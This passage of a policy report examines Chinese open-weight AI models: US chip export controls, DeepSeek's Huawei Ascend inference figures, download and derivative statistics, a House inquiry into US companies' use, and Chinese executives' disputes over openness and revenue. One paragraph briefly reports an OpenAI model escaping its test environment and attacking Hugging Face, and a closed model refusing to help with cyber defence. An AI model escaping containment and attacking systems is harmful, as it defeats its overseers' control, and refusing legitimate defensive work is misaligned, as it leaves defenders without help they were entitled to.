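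That opening did not extend to Blackwell, Nvidia's more advanced generation, but Chinese companies could still rent Blackwell chips abroad and use them over the internet. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule to stop this. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company. The law firm says the rule took effect on 19 November, although Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) had reported a 90-day delay.

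Some chips still reach China despite the controls. Gioino (2026) reported in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress in December that some of the company's chips had ended up there.

The shortage is still severe. Cheung and Wang reported in August 2026 for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind. They add that the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, and their Chinese counterparts less than $40 billion. Yet the best Chinese models are months behind the best American ones, so Chinese labs must be getting more out of each chip, finding chips elsewhere, or both.

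*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society report on the July 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, judges that Chinese labs now manage the chip shortage rather than treating it as a crisis (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Among other burdens, their engineers have to spend time adapting models to domestic chips. Several people at the conference also argued that the controls leave labs with less computing power for safety testing. This is plausible, but the argument also suits companies that want the controls lifted.

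### Letting others run the model

A lab needs chips to train a model and more chips to run it for users, which is called inference. Inference continues after training for as long as people use the model, and it requires more chips as use grows. If a lab publishes its weights, others can run the model on their own chips, so the lab doesn't have to meet all the demand itself. For example, when a hospital runs DeepSeek's R1 on its own servers, DeepSeek gains a user without needing more chips.

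The demand can be enormous. DeepSeek's models recently handled 100 trillion tokens in a week on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies that host models. That was more than the other nine models in the top ten combined, according to the Chinese technology blog 大G看科技 (2026) in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*. The figure doesn't show how much of this DeepSeek served itself, so it is only a rough sign of how much work a lab can hand over to other hosts.

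Open weights save chips for China as a whole when companies abroad host the models. If a cloud company in Shanghai serves Moonshot's users instead, Moonshot needs fewer chips but China doesn't. Many foreign hosts can buy Nvidia's best chips without difficulty. The November rule may make these hosts more valuable, because it covers data centres that provide compute to Chinese companies. It probably doesn't cover an American company that downloads Kimi K3 and sells access to its own customers.

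The lab loses foreign sales to the companies that host its model abroad. Those sales matter because, as Graylin and colleagues report, text models earn little inside China and Chinese labs increasingly depend on foreign demand. K3's licence requires larger hosts to sign an agreement with Moonshot, which may recover some of the money, but a lab with plenty of chips would probably prefer to serve those customers itself.

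### Reusing one another's methods

Labs also need chips for research, because they have to train trial models to find out whether a new design works, and many trials fail. If a rival has published a design that works, a lab can skip much of this search. For its open model Kimi K2, released in July 2025, Moonshot used an architecture very close to DeepSeek V3's. Z.ai's GLM-5, from early 2026, uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computation needed for long texts by drawing on only the most relevant earlier passages instead of all the preceding text.

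Published weights can save another team more computing than a published design, because the team can start from the finished model. In June 2026 a Huawei-led team said it had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-weight model on 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to a Shenzhen government account reported in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). The team adjusted all the weights, which takes far more hardware than the light fine-tuning most users do. But it didn't have to repeat DeepSeek's original training, which would have taken much more than the post-training did.

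It is hard to say how much compute this sharing saves. K2 and GLM-5 show that labs borrow from each other, but not how much compute Moonshot and Z.ai would have used otherwise. A lab could also describe its methods in a paper and keep the weights private, so only part of the benefit depends on open weights. American labs can read the same papers and have far more chips for testing the ideas in them. Sharing may therefore help weaker Chinese labs keep up with stronger ones more than it helps China catch up with the United States.

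### A common target for Chinese chips

Huawei's Ascend chips have to compete with Nvidia's on software as well as hardware. Running a model involves repeating a few kinds of calculation an enormous number of times, and engineers write a specialised routine for each. They have spent years writing these routines for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and Huawei needs equivalent ones for Ascend. Open weights make this easier because Huawei's engineers can run the model, see which routines are slow, fix them and check that the answers stay the same. If many customers use the same few models, the same improvements help all of them.

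There are signs that this is happening. At the Shanghai conference, Huawei, Moore Threads, Biren and other Chinese chipmakers labelled their machines as tested or ready for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba or MiniMax, according to Graylin and colleagues. Outside programmers contribute too. SGLang, an open-source project for running models, has a guide called *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* that gives tuned settings for that model on Huawei's Ascend hardware.

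DeepSeek has also written a lot of Ascend software itself. In September it published libraries for calculation and for communication between chips, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei To Develop Chip Programming Tools* (2026). On 20 October it published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its own models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December it released the code that runs its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips for ordinary users.

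With the December code, DeepSeek published a comparison with an unnamed competitor. The competitor is probably Nvidia's B200 or GB200, both Blackwell products, as 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, inferred from the hardware that DeepSeek's code supports. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Competitor |
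|---|---|---|
| Input processed per card, tokens per second | 26,030 | 77,740 |
| Output written per card, tokens per second | 7,409 | 17,840 |
| Median wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Revenue per card per hour, at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan |

An Ascend card does between a third and two-fifths as much work as the competitor's card and brings in 37% as much money. Users would hardly notice the difference, because answers start only 72 milliseconds later.

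Much of the efficiency comes from not processing the same text twice. An AI agent typically sends the model its whole history again at every step, so DeepSeek stores the results of what the model has already read. In the live data, 97.2% of the input came from this store. Only the other 2.8% needed fresh calculation, so a card could take in about 36 times as much text (1 ÷ 0.028) as if everything were new. This lets scarce chips do much more work, but the same method works on Nvidia's chips, so it doesn't close the gap with Nvidia.

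DeepSeek's figures cover two hours, one type of machine and one model, and the 80% load behind the revenue figure is an assumption, as 大G看科技 points out. The figures also leave out costs. If both kinds of card were on sale, the Ascend would make commercial sense only if buying, housing and powering it cost less than about 37% of what its competitor does. That comparison matters less to a Chinese company that can't legally buy the competitor's card.

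The gap also depends on how busy the chips are. *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, found the Huawei chip 7% behind with eight users and 64% behind with 256. A demonstration for a handful of people could therefore make the chip look nearly equal.

DeepSeek hasn't released everything another company would need to copy its service. *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), a report in the science ministry's newspaper 科技日报, quotes an analyst who says that parts of the shared store for processed text and some of the tools for spreading work across machines are still private. Outsiders who install the code are unlikely to get the same savings.

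A closed lab could have done all this work with Huawei in private. Openness matters more for other chipmakers, which can study the code and tune their chips to the same models without asking DeepSeek. It also helps Nvidia, whose Blackwell chips can run DeepInfer. SemiAnalysis, which tracks DeepSeek V4's speed on Huawei, Nvidia and AMD hardware, advertises a 100-fold improvement in 26 days. Open weights make it easier for Huawei to catch up on software, but Nvidia can keep improving at the same time.

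### What Washington can restrict

Chips are much easier to control than weights, because only a few companies can make advanced chips and labs have to keep buying more, while anyone who has a model's files can copy them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang found no replacement by August 2026. They cite Chinese legal scholars who see this as a chance for Chinese models to spread in ways that American regulators would find hard to block.

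The United States can't recall Kimi K3, but it could forbid American companies to use it or press the American site Hugging Face to take it down. By July, people in Washington were discussing labels showing where a model came from and bans on open models from particular countries. A ban could take many foreign customers away from Chinese labs, but it wouldn't affect the copies running in Chinese hospitals and government offices.

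A user who has the weights can also keep running the model if a foreign supplier withdraws its service. Supporters of this argument gained a recent example in June 2026 from American limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic did not offer its models in China, so the example matters more for customers in other countries who depend on an American service.

A closed model can also be unavailable because it refuses the task. According to Graylin and colleagues, defenders turned to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that summer after an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, because a closed American model had refused to help with cyber defence. Users decide whether to run an open model, but a downloaded model doesn't improve by itself.

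### Training still depends on foreign chips

Nvidia chips are hardest for Chinese labs to replace when training a new frontier model, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly for weeks and a fault in one can delay the rest. In June 2026, Chinese chipmakers were doing well at inference but struggling with training, according to Feng (2026), *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*.

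People who work with Huawei's chips told Graylin and colleagues that the chips were roughly two generations behind the international leaders. Frontier training in China therefore still relied largely on Blackwell-class hardware, which labs used through partners abroad. Moonshot, for example, has allegedly used Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. This evidence comes from conversations at a conference, so it isn't enough to establish what share of training happens offshore. But these people had little reason to exaggerate their dependence on foreign chips, unless they hoped to get the controls relaxed.

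Training on Chinese chips is making some progress. Z.ai has trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Ascend chips, and Huawei has built the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips to work more like one large computer. Graylin and colleagues say this approach is an expensive but workable way to speed up training, but is less effective at lowering the cost of each token. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next main model, V5, on the Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*), but it has not confirmed the plan.

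Open inference software could help with training indirectly. The analyst in 科技日报 suggests that if companies move more of their everyday requests to Ascend, they can keep their Nvidia chips for developing new models. That only works if Huawei can make enough chips, and Liang has said that production capacity is still a constraint. Chinese contacts at the Shanghai conference thought China was about five years away from having a usable domestic version of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

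The November rule targets the offshore data centres that Chinese labs use in the meantime. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out two weeks before the rule took effect, so its strong results don't show how well Chinese labs would manage without those data centres.

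## How widely do developers abroad use Chinese models, and what does China gain?

Chinese models are now the most common starting point for developers who build on open weights, and some large American companies use them. On Hugging Face, Chinese models lead in downloads and in the number of new models that people make from them. Actual use is harder to measure, because outsiders can't observe a model that a company runs on its own servers. China's labs have clearly gained a better reputation, but there is less evidence that they have made much money. Once someone has downloaded a model, it gives China little power over that person.

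### Downloads

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models released since ChatGPT. By its count, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

A download here means any request for a model's files on Hugging Face, by a person or a program. Many software teams test their code automatically after every change. If each test fetches a small model, the team can generate thousands of downloads without using the model for anything else. A company that fetches a model once, keeps a copy and uses it to serve millions of customers may add only one download to the count.

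Download counts probably overstate how widely Qwen is used, because it includes many small models. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Among models with more than 250 billion weights, DeepSeek leads with 47% of downloads.

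China's share also depends on which downloads are included. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models had received 41% of the site's downloads over the past year, but other counts range from 17% to 56%.

| Who reported it | Downloads included | Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meinhardt and colleagues | All of Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
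| Hugging Face | All of Hugging Face | Year to March 2026 | 41% | Not given |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 main language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |

Lambert and Brand's percentages are higher partly because they count only models from established organisations. Individuals and groups without a clear home country account for about half of all downloads on Hugging Face. The jump from 17.1% to 41% probably reflects both real growth and a change of method. The 17.1% figure appears to come from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025), which used internal Hugging Face records with repeated downloads removed. This method should handle automated requests better than the public counts do.

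Qwen had about 2.05 billion downloads on Hugging Face from January to mid-August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Alibaba reports more than 3 billion. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, described that figure as six months of downloads, but China Daily called it a cumulative total across all platforms, which seems more likely.

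These totals include downloads inside China, so they overstate use abroad. Hugging Face notes that people typically use models most in the region that produced them.

### Derivative models

Developers who fine-tune a model and publish the result on Hugging Face can add a tag naming the model they started from. Lambert and Brand found from these tags that Chinese models were the basis for 10% of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70% in February 2026. Qwen alone accounted for 69%.

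Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March 2026, and by 1 December the number had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). Alibaba claims more than 300,000. These counts, too, depend on the definition used. Hugging Face's March figure rises above 200,000 if it includes every model with a Qwen tag.

A derivative is better evidence of use than a download, because somebody had to make it. But many derivatives hardly matter. About half of all models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and Lambert and Brand attribute a jump in derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam. The count also leaves out derivatives that companies keep private, which may be the most valuable.

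### Requests and surveys

Routing services such as OpenRouter measure how much models are used by counting the tokens that pass through them. Lambert and Brand found that, among the ten most popular open models on OpenRouter each month, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. By mid-2026 the six most popular models on the service, open or closed, all came from Chinese companies, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*.

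OpenRouter's data covers only part of the market. It excludes companies that buy directly from OpenAI or run Qwen themselves. Developers often choose a routing service so they can switch to a cheaper model, which probably raises the share of Chinese models in the data.

Counting tokens also makes cheap models look more commercially important than they are. GLM-5.2's list price is $4.40 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5's is $50, according to 凤凰网. At those prices, GLM-5.2 has to generate more than 11 times as many output tokens to bring in the same revenue.

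In April 2026 the chairs of two US House committees wrote that Chinese models had reportedly grown from 1% of "global AI workloads" in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. Their letter is quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The claim is much too broad, because much of the world's AI use is private and nobody can measure all of it. The figure probably comes from a routing service.

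Survey evidence is limited. The bank UBS reported in June 2026 that about 60% of companies were limiting their AI spending in some way, according to 龙. One common method is to reserve the most expensive models for difficult work and give simple tasks to cheaper ones, including Chinese open models. Demand for Chinese models might grow as a result, but the UBS figure doesn't show how many companies have chosen one. Vercel, which hosts web applications, found that open models handled almost a third of the AI requests on its platform that month, but that figure includes open models from every country.

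### What Congress found at three companies

The two House chairs, both Republicans, published the results of their investigation on 20 November 2026. John Moolenaar chairs the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino chairs the Homeland Security Committee. They had obtained documents and briefings from three American companies, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main details:

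- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, had tried models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.
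- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the original.

The usual statistics can easily undercount the practice. Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese developer, so their use would not appear in any Chinese company's sales, and Cursor's customers had no easy way to know what model they were using. Lawmakers picked these three companies, so we can't infer from them how common the practice is.

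In the foreword to their House Homeland Security Committee report (2026), the chairs fear that Chinese AI models will spread as cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment did through rural American phone networks, before Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. They argue that models will be harder to trace than equipment because people can adapt and rename them. They also accuse Chinese labs of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities.

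The chairs made 12 recommendations, including building American open-weight models, setting a standard for recording where a model came from, and testing Chinese models systematically, according to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. An "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product would have revealed the origin of Composer 2. The chairs also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The restriction would also cover federal systems, with a narrow process for waivers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

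The companies' main argument for using Chinese models is cost. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", and Anysphere said Composer 2 performed about as well as the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Control is another attraction. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a technology company shouldn't rely for its core abilities on a service it can't inspect or control. Hugging Face benefits when others agree, but the argument is a good one for a business like Cursor, whose main product depends on the model.

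The chairs accept much of this. They found that American developers had yet to match the Chinese combination of price, performance and flexibility. In the ranking they used, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon's Ergo came out after they published, so the ranking does not include it. They also accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China.

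Chinese industry experts dismissed the inquiry into DoorDash as politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but the point about costs follows from the chairs' own findings, because a company that has to give up a cheap model will pay more until somebody offers an equally good replacement.

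### How use could become influence

Chinese labs could benefit from this use even when nobody pays them. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that wide adoption helps developers improve their models, which brings further adoption. The House chairs quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who hope for "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This is evidence that some people in China want foreign users to become dependent on Chinese models, but not that those users have become dependent.

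A team that has learned Qwen's quirks and prepared its data for it has some reason to choose the next version. The best evidence of this habit is that Qwen held at least 40% of new derivatives from May 2025 to March 2026. But developers can switch quickly. Meta's Llama models had 37.4% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2025 and none by August. Hugging Face also found that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average.

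Shared formats probably weaken China's influence more than they strengthen it. The same popular programs can run Qwen, Llama and Google's Gemma, so a developer who leaves Qwen can keep most of the surrounding software.

**Derivative models.** A lab can learn from the improvements that outsiders publish, but it learns little from private work like Airbnb's. The lab can also influence what outsiders build. If it keeps its training data and code private, its decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model, as the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out. Those defaults may include political bias. Composer 2 is a clear case of an American product that contains Chinese work, but it carries Anysphere's name, and its customers are Anysphere's.

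Reputation is the gain with the strongest evidence. DeepSeek's R1 became the most liked model on Hugging Face, where Llama models had dominated a year earlier. Chinese companies also made up most of the organisations whose research papers received the most votes there. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, researchers at the labs see open release as a way to gain credibility in the global AI community. That very likely helps with hiring, but likes and votes don't measure whether anyone took a job because of it.

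Cloud sales are the most direct way to make money from free models. Alibaba offers Qwen through its cloud to businesses in Southeast Asia, Africa and elsewhere, which Rai says gives it a reach that many rivals lack. A customer who starts with a free model may later pay Alibaba to run it. But Airbnb chose servers in the United States, and download figures don't show which choice is more common.

### How much leverage does China get?

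Beijing could order a Chinese provider to cut off foreign customers of a hosted service, but it can't take back or switch off a model whose weights a company has already downloaded. The comparison with Huawei is weakest here. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model, which it had built into a larger system, could take up to six months, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Even in the difficult case, the old model would keep working while engineers replaced it. The Huawei programme was expensive largely because workers had to remove physical equipment from many sites. The chairs are right that a renamed model is harder to find than a radio mast, which is a reason to keep better records.

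Dependence on future releases is more serious. A model that was excellent in July may look poor by the next spring, and a business that relies on Chinese open models expects a better one every few months. When the Chinese government proposed new export controls in October 2026, the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times that a cutoff could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than China's own AI industry (*No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, 2026). She thought Beijing was making clear that it could stop the supply of models, but was not doing so.

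Licence terms can also tighten from one release to the next. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to sign an agreement, but a host that doesn't want to sign can stay with an older model on its original terms or switch to another developer's model.

How much a cutoff would hurt users depends on how good the alternatives are. Raschka calculates that on 1 December 2026, Amazon's Ergo was about three months further behind the closed frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Chinese releases had stopped that day, users who wanted the best open model could at first have kept using K3.1 Pro. If American open models then kept improving at the same pace as the closed frontier, they would have matched K3.1 Pro in about three months. After that, users would have had to accept open models about three months further behind the frontier than before, or pay for closed ones. The loss could be larger if American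 companies release open models mainly to compete with Chinese ones. Rai describes new open models from Meta and Nvidia in the summer of 2026 as part of that competition.

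## Why have Chinese technology executives disagreed about opening their models?

Chinese executives have disagreed about open models mainly because they have different views on how a lab can pay for itself. Executives on both sides have rarely mentioned safety. In 2024 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued that only closed models could earn enough to buy computing power and hire good staff. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek thought that secrecy gave a company only a short lead, and that openness helped attract researchers. Baidu began opening its models in 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 had shown how much attention an open model could win. By 2026 several startups had found paying customers, but training had become so expensive that Li's worry about money was relevant again.

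### Robin Li's case for closed models

On 11 April 2024 Li told Baidu's staff that open-source language models mattered little. Liu (2024) reports in *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says* that he contrasted them with Linux and Android. Programmers can read the code of those systems, find mistakes and send in corrections. They can't do this with a model's weights, because nobody can tell from the numbers why the model behaves as it does. Li said Meta invited people to contribute to Llama but still did the main work itself.

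He also thought a closed model was easier to sell. "Only by making money can we attract computational resources and talent," he said, according to TechNode (2024). In his view, this was why the best models in China and the United States were closed.

Li's third argument, quoted in Futu's *Li Yanhong's internal speech revealed*, was that a closed model must be cheaper to run and faster to respond than an equally capable open one. Companies that run a downloaded model on their own servers do usually pay more than they would for a hosted service, unless they use it heavily. But a cloud provider can host an open model just as efficiently as a closed one, so these savings don't depend on keeping the weights secret.

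Li held to this position all year. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 4 July, he accepted that open models were useful for research and teaching, but said they didn't suit most other uses, according to Moomoo. In September he told staff again that open models had no advantage in efficiency or cost, according to Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024).

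### Zhou Hongyi and Liang Wenfeng

Caixin's *Daily Tech Roundup* (2024) reported on 26 June 2024 that Zhou Hongyi, who runs the cybersecurity company 360, had called the claim that open models were inferior "nonsense". Zhou and Li had different commercial interests. Baidu was trying to sell access to its own model, while 360 was adding language models to its products and stood to gain from free ones. Li had the better case at the time, since the strongest models were closed. Seven months later R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which made it much harder to argue that open models were bound to be worse.

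Liang gave a fuller argument in a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk translated. The interviewer asked how DeepSeek could protect itself if it published its inventions, such as a method that greatly reduced the memory a model needs. Liang replied that "moats created by closed source are temporary", and that even OpenAI's secrecy hadn't stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which learned by doing the research. He added that the company lost nothing by publishing, and that researchers took pride in seeing others follow their work. Asked whether DeepSeek would eventually close its models, as OpenAI and the French company Mistral had done, he said it would not.

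The value of a temporary lead depends on how long it lasts and whether the company needs the money. Liang said that copying a technology takes time and costs money even when it isn't secret, so a lab with a six-month lead could earn a lot before others catch up. DeepSeek could afford to give up that income because Liang's hedge fund was paying for its research. He said in the same interview that money had never been the problem and that the real difficulty was American limits on chips.

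DeepSeek's prices also made Li's claim about costs look doubtful. When the company released V2 in May 2024, it charged about 1 yuan per million tokens, which Liang said was slightly above cost. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu cut their prices soon afterwards. This shows that an open model could compete with closed ones on price. It doesn't prove that openness makes a model cheaper to run, because V2 was cheap due to its design.

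There is also some evidence for Liang's argument about talent. Liu (2026), in a magazine feature about Moonshot, reports that staff wondered what to tell job candidates who also had an offer from DeepSeek and asked why they should choose Kimi. Moonshot's algorithm team was mostly excited by R1's success, because it showed that a little-known Chinese startup could earn respect around the world. DeepSeek's openness probably helped it hire, though a very good closed model might have attracted candidates too.

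### Baidu changes course

In March 2023, Baidu became the first large Chinese technology company to launch a rival to ChatGPT, and by the end of that year it said its chatbot had 100 million users, according to Fortune (2025). Chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot later became more popular than Baidu's, while Qwen and DeepSeek won more recognition among developers.

The company changed its position over the first half of 2025:

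- On 16 March it launched Ernie 4.5 and a reasoning model, X1. It made both free for chatbot users, earlier than planned, and said it would open its Ernie models from 30 June. Fortune (2025) called this a major strategic shift after DeepSeek's rise. Baidu had also added DeepSeek's R1 to its own search engine.
- On 25 April it launched faster versions of both models and cut prices sharply. Li used the event to criticise DeepSeek's model as slow and expensive, according to Chang and Chen (2025), in *Baidu cuts AI costs, takes swipe at DeepSeek's 'slow and expensive' model*.
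- On 30 June it released the weights of Ernie 4.5.

Competition best explains the reversal. The government had favoured open source for years without persuading Baidu to publish Ernie, but the company changed its plans within two months of R1's release. Li's argument for closed models had also depended on customers paying for them. By the spring of 2025 Baidu was giving its chatbot away and cutting its prices for developers, so it had less income to protect. Opening Ernie gave it a chance to win back developers who had moved to Qwen and DeepSeek.

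The decision doesn't show that Li had changed his mind about which kind of model was better. In April he was still criticizing DeepSeek's speed and cost, and Baidu had launched an improved version of Ernie 4.5 two months before it released the original's weights. Baidu was also behind, so it had less to lose by publishing its model than a company with the most popular model in China would have had. ByteDance, whose chatbot had overtaken Baidu's, kept its best models closed.

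### Selling a model that is free

The simplest way to make money from an open model is to sell API access to customers who lack the chips or engineers to run it. DeepSeek relies heavily on these sales. Because R1 and its successors use the MIT licence, DeepSeek earns nothing when a company installs them on its own servers, so ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* infers that DeepSeek's business customers must be paying for API access.

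This business can be profitable if the model is cheap to run. In February 2025 DeepSeek estimated that R1 could bring in $562,027 a day, at a profit of 545% over costs. That was a best case, because DeepSeek assumed that it charged for every token at R1's full price, although much of the use was free, and it didn't include the cost of developing the model. By June 2026 the company's annualised revenue had reached at least $400 million, according to Yang, Liu and Osawa (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*. (Annualised revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it can fall as quickly as it rises.)

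Moonshot is growing quickly too. Its annual recurring revenue, a similar measure that counts only repeat business such as subscriptions, passed $100 million in early March 2026, a month after it released Kimi K2.5. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) says some customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars for priority access to its computers. When Moonshot raised $2 billion in May, its financial adviser put annual recurring revenue above $200 million, according to Fortune (2026). Investors valued the company at over $20 billion, roughly 100 times that revenue, so they were paying mostly for expected growth.

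MiniMax has reported the highest figure of the three. Its founder, Yan Junjie, said its annualised revenue had passed $800 million by August 2026, with more than 80% coming from business customers, according to Yang (2026), in *MiniMax创始人闫俊杰：将一直开源直到实现AGI*. That share could include both API sales and enterprise support, which means helping customers install a model and adapt it to their needs. Other companies can offer the same support for an open model, so it is hard for the lab that released it to keep that business to itself.

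All three figures come from the companies or from people close to their deals, and none shows what the labs spend on training. But they show that customers will pay for a model they could download for free. Most of the growth may have to come from abroad because text models earn little in China, although Graylin and colleagues found that customers there do pay for video generation.

### Moonshot's tightrope

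A company that sells API access to its open model can be undercut, because a rival can download the model and sell access for less. Moonshot first responded by asking for publicity. Its licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, required companies to show the model's name in any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). With K3 a year later, Moonshot began asking large hosts for a share of their revenue.

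Exploring ChatGPT, citing Reuters, says Moonshot has sought up to 30% in some agreements. It has signed deals with the Chinese company Chinasoft International and the American cloud provider DigitalOcean, but neither has disclosed its percentage. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3. If a host charged the same price and paid the full 30%, Moonshot would receive $4.50 without using any of its own chips. That is slightly more than the $4.40 Z.ai charges for the same amount of output from GLM-5.2.

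Interconnected describes the licence as an attempt to balance competing aims. Moonshot wants the attention an open release brings, because few Americans had heard of the company before they tried its earlier open models. It also needs other companies to host the model. Three days after it unveiled K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. But it wants some of the money those hosts make, especially if it hopes to become a public company.

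The new terms carry a political risk. An American host that only downloads a model has no contract with its Chinese developer, and it isn't clear that courts would let the US government forbid the download. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that the law might treat the files as exempt information. A revenue-sharing contract is much easier to block because it is clearly a business transaction with a Chinese company. If the US government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, American hosts would have to stop paying it and could lose their right to sell K3 under the licence.

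Other companies besides Moonshot are looking for ways to charge. 钛媒体 argued in September 2026 that Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax were all using open-source licences to collect money. That overstates what Z.ai is doing, at least with GLM-5.2, which anyone can sell under the MIT licence without paying.

### Why Alibaba and ByteDance have different incentives

Alibaba can make money from free models through its cloud business. It can also give away small models and sell access to the strongest one, hoping that developers who start with the free versions will pay when they need a better one. Earlier in 2026 Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks Alibaba probably did this for commercial reasons, since it has the infrastructure to serve many users and can sell them other services once they sign up. Leaders of other Chinese labs gave Graylin and colleagues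 the same explanation, and said the government hadn't pressed them to close their own models.

Alibaba returned to open weights with its largest Qwen3.8 model, but asked large hosting companies to share their revenue, much as Moonshot had. It then kept Qwen4-Max closed. These changes suggest that Alibaba chooses the approach it expects to earn the most from each model, rather than following a principle.

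ByteDance needs open releases less than any of the startups do, because Doubao already has a huge audience. ByteDance can also offer its rivals' open models in its office assistant while keeping its own best models closed. Its strategy is the closest of any big Chinese company's to what Li recommended in 2024.

### Can the startups afford to stay open?

Liang repeated his commitment to open models at a meeting with investors in 2026, saying that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open and that openness was compatible with making money, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. That account relies on a leaked transcript that DeepSeek hasn't confirmed. But Bloomberg had separately reported a similar pledge to investors, as Fortune (2026) notes, so Liang probably did make the commitment. He made the pledge before DeepSeek announced its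 new release policy in December.

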